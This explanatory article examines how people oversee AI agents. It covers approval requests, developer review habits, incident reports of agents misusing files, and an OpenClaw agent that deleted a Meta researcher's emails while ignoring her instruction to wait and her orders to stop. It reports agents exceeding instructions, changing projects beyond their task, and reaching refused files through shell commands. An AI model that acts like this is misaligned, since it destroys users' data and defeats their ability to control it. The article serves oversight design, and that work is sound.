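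People can realistically watch most turns, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent can help by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

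The same study looked at 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 percent in the most complex. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, so a person who reviewed just those would see one action in 125. However, a language model made these judgements, often without seeing what happened to the action's result.

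### How developers divide up the checking

Usage records can't show why people skip a review or what they do instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They described four kinds of oversight work:

| Oversight work | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Listed forbidden actions and wrote standing instructions about the project | Agents did not always follow the instructions |
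| Planning together | Revised the plan, split up the task, sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring live | Glanced at the log, stopped the agent if it ran unusually long | An agent that had gone wrong often stayed off course after a correction |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, asked another model | The code was unfamiliar, and each new attempt needed a complete review |

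The developers rarely monitored agents live. The researchers suspect this is because they delegated small tasks, which the agent finished quickly and which they could test separately. This was the developers' own version of step review, in which they controlled how much to check at once by choosing how much to delegate, then judged each piece by its result. This approach avoids dozens of approval requests and still exposes a mistake before the next piece builds on it, but it can't prevent the agent from taking an irreversible action while working on a piece.

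The later review was often quick. Many developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One read the plan, commented on anything he disliked and said of the work that followed, "I don't care what it does in between." Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the material was new to them. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

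Relying on a plan is risky even if the plan is good, because the agent may depart from it, as one did in the Waypoint study. Anthropic believes users examine plans more closely than actions. If so, their attention protects them only as far as the agent follows the plan.

A few developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know what it did. Several let agents work freely on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large company, and all 17 used agents regularly, so their habits may not be typical. Agents were also less capable at the time of the interviews, which took place a year before Anthropic published its usage figures.

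### Who reads an approval request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and probably did, because most said their attention depended on the request. About three quarters checked more carefully if the request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6 percent did so if it was unexpected.

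These answers fit the idea that people save their attention for dangerous actions. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and people may overestimate how reliably they notice such commands. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work planned to read nothing, test the result and release it if it worked.

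Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A person may have clicked "allow" fifty times because they were tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from those clicks to run the action automatically is basing a rule on lapses of attention. Predictors that use people's past interventions to learn when to ask them have the same problem.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and switched to another method, and he couldn't tell whether it respected his refusals. Sometimes the user wants an alternative. If the traveller refuses a flight with a night-time connection, the agent should look for a different flight. But if she refuses to let it read her saved passwords, it should not look for them in her email. Salerno and colleagues recommend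 separate controls for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Agents also did unwanted things that their permissions allowed. One agent was told to change one project in a folder, but it had access to the whole folder and changed other projects too. More than half of the respondents asked for finer control over what agents can access, and 57.9 percent wanted a lasting record of what agents had done.

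### Requests that people objected to

Many complaints about supervision concern how the agent asks, even when they sound like objections to being asked at all. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 73,093 Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model sorted the posts by what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent they discussed, and whether they got what they wanted.

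In the posts the researchers read closely, users objected to requests about steps they had already approved and to requests they could not answer. One user kept getting permission requests from his computer for things he had told the agent to do, and concluded that he had set it up wrong. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared. A third, however, was content with a single rule that the agent send nothing out without a person's consent.

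Ma and colleagues distinguish gates, records and requests. A gate is a limit that the user sets once and that holds without further attention. A record lets the user check the work later. A request needs an answer while the agent is working. In their account, gates and records place little burden on the user, and most of the annoyance comes from requests. The distinction is useful, although the rule about outgoing messages combines a gate with requests, since the limit is permanent but somebody has to approve each message.

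The broader figures show the same pattern. Writers got what they wanted in 67.7 percent of posts about approval and intervention, compared with 54.6 percent of all posts. But the share fell to 29.4 percent in posts that described the effort of supervising as the result of using the agent, partly because people seldom write about that effort unless it bothers them. The account of which requests people disliked also comes from a small sample, since only 40 of the 240 excerpts the researchers read closely were from the group of posts about reviewing and controlling the agent. These data don't measure whether the welcome requests caught more errors than the unwelcome ones.

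### Reports of agents misusing files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of the reports, somebody had suffered harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. They attributed each report to one or more causes in the model, the harness or the user's review.

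Missing or uninformative user review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what would happen, for instance because it named a script without showing its contents. Six reports involved both problems. One user had switched off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

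The reports can't establish whether automatic approval makes damage more likely. The 80 cases make up 28 percent of the collection, which is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. If other agents' users behaved similarly, unchecked sessions would hardly be overrepresented in the collection. This comparison is rough because the products and dates differ. A proper comparison would need the number of sessions in each mode, including those in which nothing went wrong.

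The reports are better evidence about what happens after a mistake. Where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered the lost data, 40 percent of the harm was at least partly permanent, and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. Forty-two percent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks reached beyond the project the agent was working on, where a programmer's usual version history offers no protection.

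Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so the user would have to spot it in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users had to respond less often. YoloFS still pauses before the agent opens a sensitive file, such as one containing a password, because reading it can't be undone.

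This arrangement uses outcome approval for changes that can still be undone and action approval for those that can't. It works well for files, but it can't hold back a deletion that an email service carries out on its own servers.

### An inbox deleted despite an instruction to ask first

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted much of the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where, according to TechBriefly (2026), it worked well for weeks. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

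The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue was away from the computer and used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), which also describes her screenshots of the ignored orders. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there, but by then it had deleted more than 200 emails. The agent later produced an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports.

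Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may leave things out. She believes the summary left out her instruction not to act. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she could learn little about the danger from weeks of good results there. Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

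The account is Yue's own, and her explanation of what happened inside the agent is a plausible inference. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent had lost an instruction through compaction, and 38 in which it had apparently ignored one.

### A request in words and an enforced pause

Yue's instruction could work only as long as its text stayed in the conversation and the model acted on it. The same was true of her orders to stop and of the agent's promise for the future, which a later compaction could also remove.

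With an enforced pause, the harness blocks each deletion until the user approves it, whatever text the model has processed, lost from its context or misinterpreted. For stricter control, the user can give the agent an account that can read email but not delete it.

| How the user sets the limit | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask me before deleting anything" | The model | The model ignores the sentence, compaction removes it, or hidden instructions in an email override it |
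| A required approval before each deletion | The harness | The rule doesn't cover every way of deleting, or the user approves without reading |
| An account that cannot delete | The email service | The agent can still do other damage, and the user has to delete messages by hand |

The rule has to cover every way of producing the effect. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a harness restricted its own file tools but not the commands an agent could type, so an agent that was refused permission to open a file with a file tool could open it with a command. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter about sending private data to outsiders. Its reviewing model is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

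An enforced pause would also have needed to cover a sensible number of emails at a time. If OpenClaw had asked Yue about 200 emails one by one, she might have started approving them out of habit long before the end. A single list of everything it proposed to delete would have been closer to what she had asked for, and she could have checked it for messages she wanted to keep. Moving the emails to a folder she could restore them from would have protected her if she overlooked any.

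The same applies to stopping an agent. A message saying "stop" works only if it reaches the model and changes what it does next, while a stop button in the harness ends the run whatever the model does. The button also has to be within the user's reach. Yue's only reliable control was on a computer elsewhere, much like the approval windows on the machine without a screen.

The traveller is safer if the harness always stops the agent before payment, sends the request to her phone and treats no answer as a refusal. If she only types "ask me before you pay" at the start of her booking, that instruction may have dropped out of the conversation by the time the agent has read several pages of fares and conditions and reached the payment page.
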